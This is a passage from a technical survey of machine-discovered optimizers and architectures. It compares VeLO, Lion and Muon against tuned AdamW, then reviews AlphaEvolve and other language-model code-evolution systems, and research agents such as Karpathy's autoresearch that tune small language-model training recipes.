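Lion fits in three lines of algebra. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) uses two networks instead of a formula. For each array of weights in the model, such as one layer's matrix, a recurrent network with 512 units receives a summary consisting of the mean and variance of the weights, running averages of the gradient and its square, the current loss, and the share of training already completed. It outputs the weights of a second, tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each, which computes the change to each weight in the array. This split reduces computation because the large network runs only once per array at each step, and only the tiny one runs for every weight.

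Training VeLO (called meta-training) meant training other models with it to the end, measuring their final loss, and adjusting VeLO's own weights $\theta$ to lower that loss. The final loss $L$ can jump after a minute change to $\theta$, which makes ordinary backpropagation unstable here. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies instead, which estimate the gradient from random nudges:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)}{2\sigma}\,\epsilon_i$$

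Each $\epsilon_i$ is a random vector, and $\sigma$ sets how far it shifts $\theta$. If a model ends training with a lower loss under $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$ than under $\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i$, VeLO's weights move in the direction of $\epsilon_i$. Averaging smooths out the jumps, but every term requires complete training runs.

The training tasks were random combinations of network type, size, dataset and loss function, and each update used 10,000 to 40,000 of them. Losses on different tasks have different scales, so the program rescaled each task's gradient to length one before averaging. The work used 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. This was about 40 times the chip time of Lion's search, although the chips differed.

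Metz and colleagues tested VeLO, without tuning it, on 83 small tasks, each of which takes less than an hour on one chip. They counted how many steps Adam, at the best of 15 learning rates, needed to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than 4x faster on about half and more than 16x faster on 14%. It also usually beat NAdamW, which combines NAdam with AdamW, even when NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials per task.

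### VeLO on other people's tasks

Those 83 tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four larger jobs from a public benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons: classifying ImageNet photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting the properties of molecules. Their baselines used default settings, with no tuning for each job. An optimizer passed if it reached a target within the time allowed. Faster optimizers scored higher, up to 1.00 for one that was fastest on every job.

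| Optimizer | Training targets reached | Speed score | Validation targets reached | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect 25% fewer steps | 1 of 4 | 0.16 | 3 of 4 | 0.74 |

VeLO was trained to lower the training loss, but it was clearly slower at this than untuned Adam. Part of the reason is overhead, since each VeLO step on the advertising job took 39% longer than a NAdamW step.

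The last row of the table covers VeLO's one setting, the number of steps the run will last, which the user must specify in advance. With the shorter estimate, VeLO reached the training target on the advertising job but not on the molecule job. With the full estimate, it reached the target only on the molecule job. Rezk and colleagues therefore reject the claim that VeLO needs no tuning.

VeLO did better on validation data, which is held out from training, than the overall verdict of Rezk and colleagues suggests. It had the highest speed score on that data, and validation performance is closer to what users care about than training loss is. Rezk and colleagues think VeLO benefited from minimizing the training loss less thoroughly, because several of these jobs overfit. If so, ordinary regularization should give the baselines the same benefit. On ImageNet, a baseline with tuned hyperparameters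 reached 77.5% validation accuracy, compared with 72.9% for VeLO.

VeLO's 4x speedup on small, familiar tasks did not carry over to these four larger jobs, though four jobs are too few to rule out large gains elsewhere. The two main comparisons of optimizers for language models, described below, do not include VeLO.

### Lion against a tuned AdamW

The most thorough test of Lion comes from the tuned comparison by Wen and colleagues. They trained each model on one, two, four and eight times the standard amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per weight. These are the final losses on held-out text:

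| Weights | Training tokens | AdamW | Lion | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2 billion | 3.529 | 3.552 | 3.464 |
| 130 million | 5 billion | 3.409 | 3.409 | 3.369 |
| 130 million | 10 billion | 3.322 | 3.331 | 3.296 |
| 130 million | 21 billion | 3.262 | 3.252 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 3.264 | 3.268 | 3.224 |
| 300 million | 12 billion | 3.166 | 3.170 | 3.143 |
| 300 million | 24 billion | 3.094 | 3.100 | 3.079 |
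| 300 million | 48 billion | 3.043 | 3.046 | 3.032 |
| 520 million | 10 billion | 3.110 | 3.108 | 3.073 |
| 520 million | 21 billion | 3.023 | 3.029 | 3.002 |
| 520 million | 42 billion | 2.958 | 2.965 | 2.945 |
| 520 million | 85 billion | 2.913 | 2.915 | 2.900 |

Lion reached a lower loss than AdamW in two settings, the same loss in one and a higher loss in nine, mostly by less than 0.01. Wen and colleagues put its slowdown at no more than 5%, but interpolating between AdamW's losses gives a somewhat larger slowdown in a few settings. At 520 million weights and 42 billion tokens, for example, Lion needed about 9% more data than AdamW to reach the same loss. Wen and colleagues also report that Lion's disadvantage widens with model size, but this trend is hard to see in the table, and they did not run Lion at 1.2 billion weights.

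So the 2x speedup that Lion's discoverers measured on a language model trained on books did not reappear. The result is more consistent with their larger runs, where Lion and Adafactor reached the same perplexity. Lion is still useful for saving memory because its loss is about the same as AdamW's.

Lion was typical in this respect. Once all the optimizers, including AdamW, were tuned, those that treat each weight separately, as Lion and AdamW do, averaged less than a 1.2x speedup over AdamW. Speedups of 2x had also been claimed for human-designed optimizers in this group. Correcting one learning rate in the copied GPT-3 recipe gave a speedup of up to 2x, which is larger than any measured for these optimizers.

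### Why the rankings differ

Other comparisons place Lion anywhere from slightly ahead of AdamW to far behind it, and much of the variation seems to come from batch size. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) and varied the batch size. On models with 124 million weights, Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens. With 131,000 tokens it beat AdamW in short runs, and with 262,000 it was among the better optimizers even in a long run.

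Lion's use of the sign explains this. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 1 and the noise in a small batch has a standard deviation of 4. The measured gradient then has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. A batch 16 times as large cuts the standard deviation to 1, and the sign is wrong only 16% of the time. Averaging over steps lowers both percentages, but Lion's steps, unlike AdamW's, do not shrink when gradients conflict.

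Semenov and colleagues found that Lion scaled poorly to a model with 720 million weights, even with batches of a million tokens. The two best optimizers at that scale were designed by people. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average to AdamW, and MARS uses the change between successive gradients to reduce noise.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, ranked Muon above MARS. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since they never used batches below 400,000 tokens and the other team's most carefully tuned runs used far smaller ones. Methods that mainly reduce noise help more when batches are small. The batch sizes differed partly because of hardware. Wen and colleagues had 128 TPU chips, which only large batches can use fully, while the other team appears to have used one to eight GPUs. In the larger runs, where the batches were closer in size, Wen and colleagues used learning rates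 two to eight times as high as the other team's, and they tuned Muon's rate for the embedding layers separately.

Differences in tuning are large enough to change a ranking. In the smallest setting in the table above, doubling AdamW's batch size raised its loss by 0.082, more than Muon's lead of 0.065. Halving the learning rate raised it by 0.021, about the same as the gap between AdamW and Lion. Semenov and colleagues found similar effects for Lion. In one of their tests, Lion did worse than AdamW with the usual warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero) and better with a longer one.

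Two further studies fixed the budget more tightly. Kaddour and colleagues gave each optimizer up to 24 hours on one GPU:

| Model and test | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE (language understanding) | 77.9 | 71.4 |
| BERT, SuperGLUE (harder tasks) | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| T5, following instructions | 39.5 | 33.7 |

The BERT results were reported as about the same for both optimizers, but a 6.5-point gap on GLUE is hard to call a tie. The T5 runs used batches of roughly 90,000 tokens, which may have hurt Lion.

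Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, trained much larger models, with 2.7 billion weights, on 60 billion tokens. They tuned AdamW, Lion and Sophia (a human-designed optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss) on 50-million-weight models, then used scaling rules to transfer the settings to the larger ones. When every token was new, Lion's loss fell fastest at first and its runs used the fewest GPU hours, but AdamW finished with the lowest loss. When the models went through 12 billion tokens five times, Sophia finished with the lowest loss. AdamW had the best accuracy on benchmarks in both cases. Schlotthauer and colleagues had enough compute for only one run per combination, so the smaller differences may be noise. None of these studies supports a large, general speedup from Lion on language models.

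### How Muon works

Like Lion, Muon keeps one running average of gradients, but it treats the average for each weight matrix as a matrix instead of a collection of separate numbers. Any matrix $M$ can be written as

$$M = U S V^\top$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and $S$ holds the singular values, or stretching factors. Muon drops $S$ and uses approximately $UV^\top$ as the update, which is called orthogonalization.

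Suppose the averaged gradient for a tiny layer is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

It stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by 4 and the direction $(1,-1)$ by 2. The plain average would therefore change the layer twice as much along the first direction as along the second. The two optimizers turn it into

$$\text{Lion: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \text{Muon: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

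Lion's update stretches $(1,1)$ by 2 and $(1,-1)$ by 0, so the weaker direction gets no update. Muon's update stretches both by 1. In a real layer, a few directions often dominate the gradient, and Muon updates the others too.

Finding $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead divides $M$ by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and applies this formula five times, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration:

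$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X-4.7750\,(XX^\top)X+2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each Newton-Schulz step in Muon changes each singular value $s$ to $3.4445s-4.7750s^3+2.0315s^5$ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Very small values grow by a factor of about 3.4 at each step, while larger ones stay near 1. In the example, the singular values start at 0.89 and 0.45 and end at 0.69 and 1.11. Muon works even though the values never settle exactly at 1. It trains only the matrices inside the network's layers, and AdamW trains the rest, including the embeddings.

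### Muon and Lion's search space

Every Newton–Schulz step multiplies matrices, which no function in Lion's search could do. Adding matrix multiplication would have made Muon possible to express, but the search still might not have found it. The five steps take about 40 statements when written without loops, roughly twice as many as the raw Lion program had. Evolution could perhaps have found a shorter version with one or two steps.

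A program like Muon would probably have scored well in the search, because Muon's lead is largest on small models and the proxy tasks included a small Transformer trained on text. The idea behind Muon therefore existed in 2023, but the search could not reach it because of the list of functions people had chosen.

### A speedup that shrinks with scale

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon optimizer* that Muon improved the speed record by 1.35x for matching the performance of the smallest GPT-2. It also cut the record time for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. In both cases, people had already tuned the previous recipe for speed.

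Wen and colleagues measured speedups over AdamW of up to 1.4x for the smallest models and about 1.1x at 1.2 billion weights. At that larger size, NAdamW, a far simpler change to AdamW, did about as well as Muon. With 16 times the standard amount of data, Muon fell behind SOAP, another human-designed optimizer that works with whole matrices, on models with 130 and 300 million weights.

Wen and colleagues predict by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. This prediction is weak because the losses from their fitted curves, 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW, differ by 0.002, which is less than the typical error of either curve (0.005 and 0.003).

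Even the 1.1x is uncertain. At 1.2 billion weights and 193 billion tokens, it corresponds to a loss gap of only about 0.005. Wen and colleagues extrapolated Muon's settings from smaller models instead of tuning them directly at this size. When they checked the same procedure on AdamW, the loss came within 0.003 of the best. An error that large in Muon's loss would put the true multiplier anywhere between about 1.04x and 1.16x. A decline from 1.4x still seems likely, but it's unclear whether the gain keeps shrinking or levels off.

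Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had reported a speedup of about 2x. Wen and colleagues object that its scaling tests covered only the standard amount of data, and that it compared some models before training had finished. Semenov and colleagues found that the original Muon, which applied no weight decay to the matrices it trained, got worse relative to other optimizers as models grew. A version with weight decay did not lose ground at any size they tried, though it was not the best optimizer. Missing weight decay cannot explain the decline that Wen and colleagues saw, because their Muon already used it.

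### Which optimizers large models use

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with MuonClip, a modified Muon. Wen and colleagues call this the notable exception to AdamW's continued dominance, for which they cite the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama reports. The blog post *muon optimizer for dummies* puts the largest models trained with Muon at about a trillion weights. That is strong evidence that the method is stable at scale but weak evidence of a speedup, since nobody is likely to repeat a run of that size with AdamW for comparison.

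Muon has also become easy to adopt. PyTorch includes it, with an option from Moonshot that multiplies the learning rate by

$$0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$$

for a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns. An orthogonalized matrix of that shape has entries of typical size $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, so the factor brings them to 0.2 whatever the shape, close to the size of AdamW's updates. A team can then keep the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned for AdamW, which removes much of the cost of switching.

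Lion has had less success in language models. Its best-documented commercial use is still in Google's search advertising. Researchers widely use it as a baseline, and it remains an option when memory is limited.

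## Language models that evolve code, 2023 to 2026

The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion edited programs at random, and most of the results were invalid, useless or copies of earlier programs. Starting in 2023, researchers kept the evolutionary loop but had a language model write the edits. The model has learned from existing code and research papers, so its edits tend to be sensible and use known techniques. It also needs no fixed list of operations, so it can write the matrix multiplications that the Lion search lacked.

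### EvoPrompting and FunSearch

*EvoPrompting* (2023) applied this approach to architectures. A language model writes code that defines a network, and the system trains that network and scores it on accuracy and other characteristics.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the same year, evolved short functions for problems in mathematics. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor and compare the two:

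| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a stronger language model | no benefit | better results |

The longer scoring time matters most for machine learning, since training even a small network can take hours.

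### AlphaEvolve step by step

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background on the problem.
3. A language model replies with edits, each of which pairs a block of existing code with its replacement. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies a high volume of edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
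4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program on small tests first. Only promising programs go on to harder tests, which can take about 100 hours of computing per candidate.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, which keeps several partly separate populations so that one lineage cannot take over. The loop then returns to step 2.

In one run, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for ways to multiply small matrices. Its edits replaced Adam with AdamW, added noise to the gradients, and added a loss term that pushes numbers towards whole or half values. Random mutation would be very unlikely to make any of these changes in one step. After 15 mutations, the evolved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, down from the previous best of 49, which came from a method published in 1969.

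### Gains in Google's systems

Google's TPU chips multiply large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses tile sizes for one kernel (a low-level program for a single operation) used to train Gemini. It scored each rule by how fast the kernel ran on real TPUs, and Novikov and colleagues held out half of the matrix shapes for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

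The difference between 23% and 1% follows from how little of the training time the kernel takes up. If that share is $p$, a 23% speedup saves

$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.187\,p$$

of the total. For the saving to be 1%, $p$ must be about 5.3%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore save only about 5% of training time. As a compute multiplier, the actual gain is $1/0.99$, or 1.01x.

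Novikov and colleagues also report a 32% speedup for a FlashAttention kernel in one configuration used to run a Transformer on GPUs. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the figure as up to 32.5%. If attention took a fifth of the running time, such a speedup would cut the total by about 5%.

Another find assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which no further job can use. If a job would take a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and $m$ of its free memory, the evolved rule gives that machine the score

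$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A job that needs half of each scores −3. One that needs 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, because it would leave memory stranded. The rule recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's whole fleet on average, and it had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

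AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, though other design software independently found the same improvement later in the design process.

### Faster code and better learning algorithms

None of these changes affects what a model learns. The new tiling rule speeds up a matrix multiplication without changing its result, so a training run takes the same steps and reaches essentially the same loss in less time. A better learning algorithm, such as a new optimizer, lowers the loss reached with a given number of tokens. The two kinds of gain multiply, so a 1.01x faster kernel and a 1.1x better optimizer together give a gain of about 1.11x.

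Tiling rules and optimizers also fail in different ways. A tiling rule can be scored on the operation and chip where it will run, so its gain is unlikely to disappear on the real task, but it may have to change with the next chip. An optimizer works on any chip, but small proxy tasks can mislead the search for one, as they did in many of the Lion runs. AlphaEvolve's gains at Google are therefore good evidence that highly tuned code could still be improved, but they provide little evidence about undiscovered learning algorithms.

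Later uses follow the same pattern. *ArchAgent* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to design rules for which data a processor keeps in its cache, and scores them mainly by simulated instructions per clock cycle. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, describes uses in physics, electricity grids and computing infrastructure. The system became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Researchers also used AlphaEvolve on the activation function, a part of the network itself, but the gains were small and uneven.

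Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, used a similar open-source system to change how a model learns. In a network with many experts, a router can send nearly all tokens to a few of them, so designers add a penalty to the loss to balance the load. Starting from a standard penalty, the search tried just 30 programs, each of which trained a small model on 2 billion tokens. The best one added this term:

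$$\frac{0.1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}s_\ell\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\tau-f_{\ell,i})$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of experts in each layer, and $f_{\ell,i}$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ in layer $\ell$ receives. The threshold $\tau$ is $0.064/N$, or 0.1% with 64 experts, so the term affects only experts that are almost unused. The factor $s_\ell$ grows from 0.5 to 1.5 as the router concentrates on fewer experts. In a model with 2.7 billion weights trained on nearly 30 billion tokens, the new penalty did consistently better than the standard one. This is some evidence of transfer, since that model had about five times as many weights and 15 times as much training data as the model used in the search. However, the new penalty is a small repair to a human design.

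### ASI-Arch

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions made much larger claims for ASI-Arch. Their first paper on it, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (July 2025), claimed 106 state-of-the-art architectures from 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours. It compared them to Move 37, a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. The revised paper, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports 105.

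The search looked for better forms of linear attention, starting from a human design called DeltaNet. In each round, one language model proposes an architecture and writes its code, another trains it and fixes errors, and another analyses the results for later rounds. The system can look up about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers. A candidate's score is the average of its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

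Each candidate first trained at 20 million weights on a billion tokens. Of the 1,773, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu and colleagues trained about 150 of these at 340 million weights, where 105 beat the human designs, and then trained five at 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens:

| Model | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks | Training tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | 5,063 |
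| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46% | 4,959 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38% | 4,476 |
| Five searched models | 51.11% to 52.01% | 3,426 to 4,168 |

The best searched model gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, which Xu and colleagues describe as nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. However, the worst of the five searched models did not beat Mamba2. The averages are also sensitive to single benchmarks. Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet here, mostly because of a 6.6-point drop on one benchmark.

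Every model trained on the same number of tokens, but the models found by search ran 18 to 32% slower than DeltaNet. In the time those models took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more tokens, which would close at least part of the gap. The table also doesn't include a Transformer with ordinary attention.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that the number of state-of-the-art architectures grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. Any search with a constant success rate would produce this pattern, even one that learned nothing from its results. Three-quarters of the candidates beat the starting point, DeltaNet, so the count mainly shows that DeltaNet was easy to beat at small scale, not that each new architecture improved on the last.

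A language model classified the origin of each of ASI-ARCH's design ideas and attributed 52% to published research papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to original thinking. In the 105 best architectures, original thinking accounted for only 7%, and most of the designs combined known parts such as gates and convolutions. The blog post *ASI-ARCH does this hold up* accepts that the engineering is real but calls the tone "pure hype" and the system a "grad-student simulator".

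Language models often write candidates that don't work. Xu and colleagues gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced usable architectures in 37% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. ASI-Arch also found a lower loss, which may be partly because it had about 45 usable candidates to choose from and OpenEvolve had about 10.

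### Later architecture searches

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and the search space around it, but a conventional search explores that space. This seems a sensible use of the model, because much of the gain in earlier searches came from a well-designed space.

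*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) compared designs more fairly than ASI-Arch did by giving every model the same training compute, so slower designs saw fewer tokens. The search used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different scientific field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. In 80 rounds, 63 candidates reached evaluation, a far higher share than in the 120-attempt test above, though language-model reviewers had screened the proposals first.

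The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, starts from a recent human design called Gated DeltaNet-2, which stores information in a matrix. The new design adds a vector that contributes the same information to every query. When a prediction is wrong, the vector changes first and the matrix then corrects the remaining error. The vector itself builds on a published idea, and updating it first was the last of several revisions by different agents. The two designs compare as follows:

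| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million weights | New design, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion weights | New design, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding facts in long text | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

The new design kept its lead when the models were made nine times larger, which few of the searched designs in earlier sections did under equal compute, but the lead shrank on some measures. On WikiText, the lead in loss fell from 0.032 to 0.020. On the quick test of fact-finding that guided the search, the new design led by 21 points, 50% to 29%. On the full test, it led by 4 points at the same size and by 0.4 at 1.3 billion weights. All the models used the same optimizer settings, which weren't tuned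 for each model.

Liu and colleagues also ran the search with perplexity as the only score. The winning design had a much lower perplexity on LAMBADA (46.40), but did worse on the other three tests. The same could have happened in the Evolved Transformer and Primer searches.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested code evolution against simple baselines, as Li and Talwalkar had done for architecture search. The simplest baseline samples many programs from a language model, without showing it earlier attempts, and keeps the best. A sequential version generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem for each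 method.

Plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential version did so on six. Four of the problems show how varied the results were:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
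| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its column is only for reference. The sphere problem shows that $20 of sampling is not always enough. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so chance may have decided some of the close results.

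On the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the best published bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize. All the methods they ran then reached 0.3482, about 20 times the improvement from search alone. As in the image-cell searches, the search space people chose mattered more than the search method.

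Hints in the prompt mattered too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice on where to put large and small circles. The system found its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

Repeated sampling is a stronger baseline for these systems than random search was for earlier ones. Almost every random program in AutoML-Zero's space was worthless, whereas a sample from a language model is a complete attempt that draws on what people already know. The model raises $q$, the share of good candidates, before selection begins, which leaves less for evolution to add.

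Evolution can still help on some problems. Lange and colleagues tested the parts of ShinkaEvolve on circle packing and found that choosing parents by their score and number of offspring beat both repeated sampling and always editing the best program. Rejecting near-copies before running them also helped. In the table above, repeated sampling also did worse on this problem. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem.

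In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) compared 12 sequential methods with parallel sampling on five tasks, using equal numbers of tokens. Parallel sampling beat some methods but not all, and the best method changed with the task and the language model. Sequential runs tended to produce more and more similar programs, but filtering out similar programs, as ShinkaEvolve does, did not reliably improve the results. Early scores predicted final scores much better than program similarity did. Using part of the budget for parallel samples and then evolving the best of them raised the scores of established systems by 2 to 21%.

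The choice of language model also affects the results. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. Models that solved a task well on the first try usually finished well, but models with nearly equal first tries could finish with very different scores. The best searchers made frequent small improvements and stayed close to good solutions, while the novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final score. The link between frequent improvements and high scores is partly true almost by definition, since a run that keeps improving will usually end with a high score. But when the researchers mixed models to change how often a run refined its solutions, the results also shifted in the expected direction.

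None of those eight tasks involved training a network. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on CIFAR-10, starting without a seed network or fixed search space. Its method keeps a family tree of designs and extends the branches whose best descendants score highest. It beat both direct generation and a greedy method that always continued from the best of several new designs. The final networks had an average error of 2.05%, lower than NASNet's 2.40% but higher than the 1.85% that Yang, Esperança and Carlucci had reached with random sampling and a long training recipe.

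## Research agents working on training recipes, 2026

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and interprets the results over hours or days. It also chooses which candidate to edit next and when to stop, which a fixed program does in code evolution. In 2026 several groups had agents improve training recipes: the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and small parts of the architecture. Most worked on small language models, whose training runs take minutes and so allow hundreds of attempts.

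### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a simple loop in which a coding agent edits one file containing the model, the optimizer and the training code. The program trains the model for five minutes and reports its loss on unseen text in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it goes back to the best version so far and tries something else.

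Karpathy's best-known run lasted two days and used nanochat, his own small language-model project. As Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. It worked on a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy then applied the changes to one with 24. There he measured the time to GPT-2, which nanochat's documentation on Mintlify defines as the time eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats OpenAI's original GPT-2 on an average of 22 tests. It fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a speedup of 1.12x. If the gains multiply, the average per kept change is

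$$\left(\frac{2.02}{1.80}\right)^{1/20}\approx 1.006$$

or about 0.6%, and the agent kept one change for every 35 it tried. A few weeks earlier, Karpathy had cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours (1.10x) with two updates of his own, mainly lower-precision arithmetic and a larger batch. The recipe was less polished then, so large gains were easier to find.

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists the main finds. The agent added a missing multiplier that sharpened attention, regularized some embeddings that had no regularization, and widened an attention window. It also retuned AdamW's $\beta$s, the weight-decay schedule and the starting weights. Karpathy considered these real improvements but not novel research. Garry's List shows a similar pattern in another run, where most of the 15 changes kept from 83 experiments were settings such as batch size and learning rates.

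Commenters on Hacker News objected that ordinary hyperparameter tuning would have found most of these changes faster. Karpathy replied that the agent can rewrite any code and learns as it goes, and pointed to a second round that cut the time further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. That round added new parts to the architecture, including an extra skip connection, but Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code people had developed for the NanoGPT speedrun. By Kahn's account, Karpathy dismissed the older architecture searches as "totally useless by comparison", though he did not run one on nanochat.

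Another worry was that the changes might suit only one model, dataset and machine. The gain on the 24-layer model is some evidence against this, but the data and most of the code were the same. The total gain is also more certain than the gain from any single change, because in 700 noisy experiments a few useless changes will look good by chance.

### Large Discovery Models

A language model can propose sensible changes without being good at predicting which will work. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, added a statistical model to autoresearch to make those predictions. Their system, LDM, describes each program by adjustable features such as width, depth and learning rate. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which predicts the score $\mu$ of an untested program and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that prediction. LDM then trains the candidate with the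 highest expected improvement over the best score so far, $r^*$:

$$\text{EI}=(\mu-r^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z)\qquad z=\frac{\mu-r^*}{\sigma}$$

Here the score is minus the bits per byte, so higher is better. $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve, and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $z$. Suppose one candidate is predicted to beat the record by 0.002, with an uncertainty of 0.001, and another is predicted only to equal the record, with an uncertainty of 0.010. Their expected improvements are 0.0020 and 0.0040, so LDM tries the second. When progress stalls, the language model adds new features to the description, so the search can reach programs it could not represent before.

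The plain loop started at 1.0069 bits per byte and stalled at about 0.9767 after roughly 255 runs. LDM reached 0.93421 on the same type of GPU, a reduction 2.4 times as large. The plain loop might have improved further with more runs, because a longer search without the statistical model reached about 0.956 after 875 experiments. If that search also started at 1.0069, LDM's reduction was only 1.4 times as large.

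The changes LDM kept were all known techniques. The largest gain, 0.0275, came from a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. Normalizing queries and keys gained 0.0137, making the model narrower gained 0.0109, squared ReLU gained 0.0087, and Muon gained 0.0048. Karpathy's original program already used Muon, so the list seems to include techniques that the search did not have to find.

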